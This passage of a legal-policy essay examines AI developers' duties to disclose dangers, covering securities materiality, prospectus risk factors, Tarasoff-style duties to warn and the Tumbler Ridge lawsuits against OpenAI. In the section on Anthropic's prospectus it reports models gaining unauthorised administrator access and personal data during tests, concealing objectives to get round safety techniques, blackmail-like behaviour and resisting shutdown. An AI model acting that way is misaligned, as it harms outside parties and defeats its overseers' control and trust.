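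Item 303 requires managers to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances. Under SEC guidance dating from 1989, unless managers can conclude that an event is not reasonably likely to happen, they must assume that it will, and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. This is a useful way to treat uncertain findings, since managers cannot withhold them just because they do not know whether the danger is real.

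Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, which limits its control over when the four days begin. Merken and Scarcella explain that the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

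The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The theft of a model's weights would fit, and if it was material, the company would have to disclose it even if nobody had been hurt. California's SB 53 requires disclosure of such a theft only after a death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the rule's definition less well, even if OpenAI had been a listed company, because the agents worked through OpenAI's systems but the customer datasets they reached were on Hugging Face's.

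### How important a fact has to be

All three requirements depend on materiality. The US Supreme Court defined it in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders needed to know before voting on a sale of their company's assets. A lower court had asked whether a reasonable shareholder "might" consider the missing fact important. The Supreme Court thought this test would bury shareholders in trivial information. It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

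That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. It argued that talks are immaterial until the parties agree on a price and structure. The court rejected this and said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

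Suppose the developer in the biological example is a listed company worth $200 billion. The figures below are invented.

| Possible consequence of the result | Who bears the cost | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company delays the model's release | Shareholders | 30% | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| The model contributes to an epidemic that bankrupts the company | Shareholders | 0.1% | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |
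| The same epidemic kills a million people, valued at $10 million each | Everyone else | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

The expected cost to shareholders is $3.2 billion, or 1.6% of the company's value, and most of it comes from the delay. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their loss from the epidemic is capped at $200 billion however many people die. The epidemic's expected cost to everybody else is fifty times its expected cost to shareholders, but it is not a separate factor in the legal test.

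No court has set a percentage threshold for materiality. In 1999 guidance on accounting errors, SEC staff accepted 5% as a possible starting point but warned that a smaller error can be material because of what it concerns. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. The $3 billion delay would be less than 0.1% of the value of a $4 trillion company, so a specialist developer might have to disclose a test result that a technology giant could treat as immaterial.

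### Four cases about silence

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) involved facts closest to those of a company with a worrying test result. Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it, and some users had sued. Matrixx nevertheless forecast strong growth and called reports of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". Its shares fell nearly 24% after a television programme covered the complaints.

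The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of side effects cannot be material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence than that, so a reasonable investor might too. But the court also said that the mere existence of some reports is not enough, because every drug has them, and that courts must look at their source, content and context. An AI developer therefore could not dismiss a trial merely because it had twenty participants. A well-designed trial that showed a large effect would count for more than one user's anecdote.

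Two later cases concern companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers over about three years. According to the shareholders who sued, an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had told investors in its annual report that privacy failures could harm its business. Its next two quarterly reports said the risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this statement could mislead investors even though Google had fixed the flaw. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

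*In re Facebook* (2023) took the principle further. Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that other parties could misuse its users' data. It already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so, but argued that the warning was accurate because the misuse had not yet hurt its business. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed over a partial dissent, reasoning that investors could take the warning to mean that no such misuse had happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Other appeals courts need not follow the Ninth Circuit. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future from which investors learn little about the present.

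The Ninth Circuit's rule could apply to AI test results, but much would depend on how a company worded its warning. "Our models may in future become able to help people make weapons" would be misleading if a test had already shown that they could. The company could more easily defend "Criminals may misuse our models to make weapons", because nobody has yet done so.

A company can avoid telling a half-truth by not mentioning the subject at all, as Macquarie did in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule adopted in 2016 was about to reduce demand for it sharply. Macquarie did not discuss the rule. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the uncertainty. The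 Supreme Court held that Moab could not sue over silence alone under Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule that covers half-truths, even if Item 303 had required Macquarie to speak. The SEC can still enforce Item 303, but it has limited staff and thousands of companies to watch.

### Stricter rules when a company sells shares

The law is much stricter about the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before it offers shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if, on the day the statement took effect, it left out a material fact that the rules required. Buyers generally do not have to show that they read the document or that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company is liable even if it was careful. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a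 reason to question the company closely beforehand.

In *Panther Partners v. Ikanos* (2012), an appeals court applied this to a commercial danger. Before selling new shares in 2006, the chipmaker Ikanos learned that chips it had supplied to its two largest customers, the source of 72% of its revenue, were failing. The court held that the investors could sue because Item 303 had plausibly required Ikanos to disclose the uncertainty, even though the company did not yet know how many chips were defective.

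The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, and the company priced its shares at $83 the same day (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic had a material test result by then and the SEC's items required it to include the result, it would be liable under section 11 for leaving it out. A result it obtained the next day would fall under the weaker rules.

The offering came to 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion at the offer price. Damages are roughly the fall in the shares' value below that price, minus any part the company can show had another cause. If an omission caused a 10% fall, damages could reach $9.4 billion, assuming every buyer still held the shares and claimed. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

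### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company, since investors will find it hard to sue over a danger the prospectus warned them about. This encourages long lists. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median American annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The paper sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them, including risk factors, accounted for almost all the growth.

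Longer risk disclosures can still be informative. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied the first few years after the SEC began requiring risk factors in annual reports in 2005, and found that companies facing more of a particular kind of risk wrote more about it. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific risk factors were by counting names, dates, places and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific disclosures.

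The best evidence that the text contains useful information also suggests that investors overlook it. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Most companies repeat themselves from year to year, and those that change their wording tend to do worse afterwards. An investor who bet against companies that had changed their risk factors, and bought those that had not, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than a standard model of returns predicts. Share prices hardly moved when the changed reports came out, and investors seemed to work out what the changes meant only over the following months, when the bad news arrived.

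A regulator could apply the same method to AI developers at almost no cost by comparing each new filing with the last and asking the developer about every changed sentence.

Risk factors about AI are newer and have spread quickly. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks, and many described the risks only generically or gave few details of how they were addressing them. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop frontier models, so the figures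 mainly show how fast boilerplate can spread.

In February, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and a senior SEC official, Director Moloney, also criticized risk factors as excessively long and defensive, according to Jones Day's *SEC outlines 2026 disclosure reform priorities* (2026). They raised the idea of a standard set of baseline risks. This might improve AI disclosures if it removed the paragraphs that every company copies and left only what is particular to each. But if "AI could cause catastrophic harm" became a baseline risk, a developer might feel less need to disclose what its own tests had found.

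### What frontier developers have told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's section is longer than the median company's whole annual report was in 2013.

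Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out a more specific warning. The company's models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a model that misbehaves inside the company could undermine that work or affect the training of later models. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they act as intended) "may decline as a result". Investors could learn from this last warning because it describes a limit on what the company knows about its own product.

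According to Mills, the prospectus also describes incidents in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

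The *Alphabet* and *Facebook* decisions encourage this kind of disclosure. A San Francisco company that warned only that its models "could" break into other people's computers, when they already had, would risk a lawsuit in the Ninth Circuit. But Merken and Scarcella mentioned in September that Anthropic had reported the break-ins, so the prospectus mostly gave investors a legal restatement of a fact already in the news.

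The filing seems weaker on test results. Nolan quotes its statement that criminals "have already" carried out cyberattacks with AI and that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm", but this doesn't show how much any particular model helps a novice. Anthropic publishes more in the safety documents it writes for other readers, including risk ratings that can go up or down, which are more informative than a list of possible harms. In an August risk report summarised by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also said that its most concrete tests of whether AI could automate research were no longer capturing improvements in its models.

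Commentators disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger a good deal so that Anthropic can sound like a normal company. Both views could be accurate, since Mills compares the filing with what other companies tell investors and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's founders have said elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

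SpaceX described the dangers of xAI's products mostly as regulatory problems. It warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters, who saw a draft of the filing in April. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the company also listed California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's AI Act as risks. This is reasonable from an investor's point of view, because a law that forces a company to reveal dangers can cost it money.

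After SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that the filing had not mentioned how many of xAI's co-founders had left since SpaceX bought the company in February. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group thought the omission prevented investors from making fully informed decisions. Outsiders might also learn something about safety from the departure of senior scientists, but the group's argument did not depend on that.

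OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. American law lets a company discuss drafts privately with SEC staff and publish them only shortly before it starts marketing the shares. The staff could read about a danger months before the public does, but they check what the company tells investors and have no power to make a model safer.

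### Dangers to people who own no shares

Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe tend to end with the harm to the company. According to Ortutay, it says that models could improve faster than its safety measures, which could make incidents more likely and "adversely affect our business". It presents even an accident at a competitor as a threat to the industry's reputation. Item 105 requires this focus, though it may sound callous. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else.

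A defender of the present law could answer that harm to outsiders usually becomes harm to investors. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways this can happen: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Matrixx's shares fell because of allegations that customers had lost their sense of smell. If courts and regulators made companies pay for all the harm they caused, a serious danger to the public would almost always be material.

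That answer works for moderate harms but not for the largest ones, because shareholders lose nothing more once the company is bankrupt. Nolan found a related warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Harm also matters less to investors if nobody can trace it to the company, which might be the case for a weapon made with help from several models.

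Some investors have reason to care about the damage a company does to others. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more from an epidemic that closed the economy than from the failure of one AI developer. Materiality law largely leaves out these wider losses, because its test is what matters to a decision about the one company's shares. European law has gone further with "double materiality", under which large companies report their significant effects on people and the environment as well as the effects on their own finances, though the EU has since reduced the number of companies covered.

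Congress has previously required companies to disclose safety information whether or not investors would consider it material. After an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, required listed mining companies to include their safety citations and deaths in their reports to the SEC. A company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which an inspector can issue even if the mine has broken no rule.

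Putting mines' safety records in financial reports seems to have made the mines safer. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not, and found that the practice reduced citations by 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%. The records were already public on a government website, so the gain came from placing them where investors and executives would see them. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because mine inspectors issue the citations, and no inspector yet issues anything similar about AI models.

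A legislature could copy the mining rule by requiring listed AI developers to state in each annual report how many critical safety incidents they had reported to governments and how many evaluations had exceeded the developers' own published limits. The requirement would have to apply regardless of materiality. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out that Regulation S-K already has requirements with no materiality test, but the SEC is moving in the other direction. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins asked for ways to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. The rule would also not cover developers that stayed private, and companies can challenge compelled statements under the First Amendment.

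### The biological test in a securities filing

If the developer is private and is not selling shares to the public, it has no prospectus or annual report in which to disclose the result. The anti-fraud rules still apply when it sells shares privately, so it could not lawfully tell a buyer that its tests had found nothing alarming.

The result matters most if the company is about to list its shares. Its lawyers would have to ask whether a novice's success in one step towards a weapon makes the shares riskier, and because of section 11 they would probably disclose something. Stating that some of the company's unreleased models have given novices significant help with dangerous biological tasks would greatly reduce the legal risk. This would not identify the model, the step or the size of the effect, which is for the best because anyone can read the document.

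Once the company is listed, no item on Form 8-K plainly covers the result. The four-day rule does not apply because nobody has entered the company's systems without permission. If its risk factors have materially changed, the company must update them in its next quarterly report, which could be up to three months away. Item 303 would apply if managers expected the result to reduce revenue, most likely because they had decided to postpone the model. They might then tell investors about the postponement and give the reason as "additional safety work".

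A company that released the model on schedule would have no lost revenue to explain. It could argue that the result was immaterial, since most of the people in danger own none of its shares. If the result is material, the thirty people who know about it cannot legally trade the company's shares until it becomes public, but they can comply by not trading, without disclosing the result.

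## Warning the people in danger

A report to a regulator or an investor may never reach the person in danger. American courts have developed two duties meant to protect that person more directly. A psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens, and a manufacturer has to warn about dangers in its products. Some engineers may also have to warn the occupants of an unsafe building. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, survivors and the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI for not telling the police what the killer had typed into ChatGPT.

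### The *Tarasoff* case

The therapist's duty comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told staff to take no further steps to detain him and to destroy Moore's letter and notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on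 27 October he killed her.

There had been no trial, so the court assumed that her parents' allegations were true and asked whether they could sue. It held that they could, because the special relationship between a therapist and a patient can create a duty to other people. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

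Moore had told the police about the threat, but that did not defeat the claim against the therapists, because they knew that Poddar was free and that Tarasoff was unaware of the danger. The police owed her no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that their predictions of it are wrong more often than right. The Supreme Court of California answered that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill, and that unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they may save. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists in this case had actually predicted the killing. He considered such predictions inherently unreliable and would not have held a therapist liable for failing to make one. Justice Clark dissented, arguing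 that without confidentiality, patients would avoid treatment and violence would increase.

### Identifiable victims and differences between states

Four years later the same court limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile in custody had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him to his mother without telling the neighbours or the police, and within a day he killed a boy who lived nearby. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the juvenile had threatened no particular child and general warnings would do little to protect anyone. In 1985 California wrote the limit into a statute under which psychotherapists have a duty only when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* explains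 that therapists there can limit their liability by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and by notifying the police.

Other courts have gone further. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to anyone an outpatient foreseeably endangered, even if the patient had never named that person as a target. The broader duty protects more people, but it makes it much harder for the psychiatrist to know whom to warn.

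As of 2012, 23 states imposed a duty on therapists to warn or protect by statute, and another 10 did so through court decisions. Eleven permitted therapists to break confidentiality but did not require it, and six had no statute or case that gave clear guidance. In Texas, one of the permissive states, a patient told a psychiatrist that he wanted to kill his stepfather, and killed him within a month of leaving the hospital. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1999 that the psychiatrist had no duty to warn the family. State law allowed her to tell the police or medical staff but did not require it.

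A therapist can often meet the duty to protect without doing much to prevent violence. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, no state requires therapists to seek to have a dangerous patient committed, and a warning alone always satisfies the duty. The article suggests that this weakens the duty, because a therapist who gave a warning has a defence against a claim that the patient should have been in hospital. If a law lets companies comply by doing one easy thing, its drafters should expect them to do little else.

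### Whether duties to warn save lives

The best-known test of Justice Clark's prediction is by the economist Edwards (2014). *Doing Their Duty* compares changes in homicide rates across states that adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms, using a fixed-effects model to control for lasting differences between states. Edwards found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. If that rate is per 100,000 people, as is usual, a state of 10 million would have about 40 more killings a year. The proposed explanation is that some patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence.

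The result held up under the study's own alternative models and falsification tests, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. State homicide totals do not show whether the killers had avoided therapy because of these laws, or had even heard of them. Many states adopted these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when drug markets and other causes were changing homicide rates sharply and unevenly. Economists have since shown that this kind of model can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades, because the model partly compares later adopters with early ones.

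The figure also seems too large for deterrence to explain. A widely cited estimate attributes about 4% of violence in the United States to serious mental illness. Even allowing for milder conditions, deterring some patients from therapy seems unlikely to raise all homicides by 5%. The study is a reason to take deterrence seriously, but not to assume that 40 people would die in every state of 10 million.

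### Warnings about products

A manufacturer can have a duty to warn even when no one intends violence. Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), another of the American Law Institute's summaries, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe. Sellers generally need not warn about obvious dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. A warning can be inadequate because it is vague, hard to find or too mild for the danger.

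A seller may learn of the danger only after the product is in use. General Motors discovered that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair the cars that came in, but did not warn the owners. One of these cars crushed the leg of a man working in a dealer's garage. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the company should have warned the owners when it discovered the fault.

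Section 10 of the *Restatement* extends this duty to products that were not defective when sold, which makes it useful for lawful dangers. A seller must warn if a reasonable seller would, and that depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk;
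- the warning can reach them effectively and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Not every state has adopted this duty. Under section 11, a seller that must warn people about a product does not usually have to recall it. Courts also have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but other courts need not follow that ruling.

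If the duty applies, a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers will find these conditions easier to meet than a carmaker did in 1959. Most of its users have accounts, and it can put a message on their screens the same day. If it discovers that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about stopping epilepsy medicine, it can hardly argue that a warning would be too expensive. But a developer that lets people download its model often has no list of who is using it.

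Many people use AI models through another company's product, so the developer may prefer to warn that company. For prescription drugs, a warning to the doctor is usually enough, because the doctor chooses the treatment and knows the patient. But the manufacturer must warn patients directly when it has reason to know that no health professional will be in a position to reduce the risk, as in some mass vaccination programmes. For other products, under the *Restatement*, whether warning an intermediary is enough depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the seller could reach users itself.

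In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that an asbestos supplier could not leave warnings to a buyer merely because the buyer knew of the danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's warning to a hospital's software department might be enough if doctors there check the model's advice. Warning a start-up whose chatbot advises patients directly probably would not be enough, particularly if the developer could see that the start-up had never passed a warning on.

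Product warnings mostly help people who can protect themselves by using the product differently. They do little for someone a user plans to attack.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then shot six people dead at a school and killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered telling the police. They decided not to because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released her name, the company found that she had opened a second account.

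Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to refer them to Canadian police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the people suing OpenAI allege its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

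Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued in federal court in California on 2 September, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had brought on the new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the killer's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

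OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the victims' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia because the case involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A dismissal on that ground would not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

*Tarasoff* gives the plaintiffs limited help, because they would have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar. A therapist takes on individual patients and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI supplies software to hundreds of millions of people. However, OpenAI had trained staff read her messages, and it could have cut off her access. Its lawyers could answer that this makes it more like the campus police, who knew about Poddar and held him briefly but owed Tarasoff no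 duty. A claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack would avoid much of this difficulty, because it would concern what OpenAI's product did.

The lack of an identifiable victim could also be a problem if she never mentioned the school. Under *Thompson*, a threat against an unnamed member of a large group creates no duty to warn in California. Canadian law may be more flexible. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist learned that an accused man planned to kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada held that even a lawyer's duty of confidentiality could give way when an identifiable person or group faced a clear, serious and imminent danger. But it decided only that the psychiatrist could disclose the danger, not that he had to.

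The plaintiffs would also have to show that a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting nearly eight months later. This may depend on what the police would have found and whether they could have taken any action with a lasting effect.

### What companies and legislators have changed

OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. O'Leary explained that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing, and that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June. OpenAI wrote the new criteria itself and can change them again. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message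 it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone else, a regulated chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the bill requires companies to publish their policies and statistics instead of reporting incidents. The maximum administrative penalty is 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

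Bill C-34 would not have required OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP that someone may kill or seriously harm another person. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they had for contacting the RCMP. On 5 December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

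In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, but lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. In the United States, the federal Stored Communications Act permits, but does not require, the online providers it covers to disclose messages to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury.

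### A million false alarms

Suppose a law required a chatbot company to search for users who are planning a killing. The company has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning one. Its detector is extraordinarily good, catching 99% of them and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Number of users | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a killing | 1,000 | 990 |
| Not planning one | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 |

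Only about one alert in 1,000 would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent user in a million.

The company would presumably have people check the alerts before it called anyone. At ten minutes each, a million alerts would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 full-time reviewers. A large company can afford that. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, the police would receive 10,000 false reports and 891 true ones. About one report in twelve would be right, and the company would miss 109 planners. The reviewers may well do worse. They cannot interview the user, and *Tarasoff*'s critics doubted that even psychiatrists could predict violence.

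The same detector would work far better in a therapist's office. If 1,000 patients have made a serious threat and ten of them mean it, the detector would flag about ten who mean it and one who does not. The court's remark about unnecessary warnings concerned a small group like this, and it does not justify screening a billion people.

A duty to report should therefore apply to accounts that a trained reviewer has examined and judged dangerous, and should not require a search of all conversations. American law similarly requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse images they know about but not to look for them, and the national clearing house still received 20.5 million reports in 2024. Threats need a stricter filter, because a violent message is usually only a weak sign that a crime may happen, while an illegal image is evidence of one.

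However, a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. This would be easier to notice if the company published its review procedures and staffing, much as Bill C-34 proposes. The company should also have to keep a record of each case in which a reviewer recommended calling the police and was overruled, as nuclear suppliers keep their evaluations of defects they decide not to report. A regulator could use such records to investigate the main factual dispute over Tumbler Ridge without waiting for a lawsuit.

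### Privacy and people who need help

Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thought that any law on reporting users to the police would have to be narrow to protect privacy. She told 620 CKRM that a legal standard would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If she is right, a statute would mainly help by stopping companies from weakening the standard or ignoring it when a report might embarrass them.

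Critics of Bill C-34 expect companies to report too much even without a firm duty to report. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues in the Epoch Times that the bill's vague AI rules and large fines will push companies to send the police false alarms. The police could then read private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. He adds that a chatbot cannot interrupt dangerous conversations unless the company monitors every conversation.

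His point about fines seems right, and a law could address it by penalising a company for having no proper procedure instead of for each wrong judgement. The point about monitoring is weaker. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, and users lose much more privacy when an employee or a police officer reads the conversation. The bill is also inconsistent about privacy, since it excludes a threat sent to a friend by private message but covers the same words typed to a chatbot.

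Deterrence may be the larger drawback. If the many people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts believed that an honest answer could lead to a police visit, some would stop talking about them, and not all of those people would go to a doctor instead. Bill C-34 handles this fairly well, because its guidelines on notifying the RCMP concern only danger to other people. For someone who is suicidal, the chatbot has to offer a human being to talk to. People planning violence could also switch to a model on their own computer, where no company sees their conversations, so a reporting duty would mainly catch those who are careless or ambivalent.

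### The biological test without a victim

Neither duty would require the developer in the biological example to warn anyone. No patient or user has threatened violence, and the victims of any attack the model contributed to could be almost anyone. The product duty fails because the developer has not sold the model, and because people who might one day catch an engineered disease could do nothing useful with a warning. A public warning could even do harm by revealing to would-be attackers which model to steal.

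Public health law can protect people whom nobody can yet identify. A doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis reports the case to the health department, which traces the patient's contacts and warns them. The doctor does not have to find everyone who shared a bus with the patient. The department can act as an intermediary for people who don't know they are in danger, much as a prescribing doctor does for patients.

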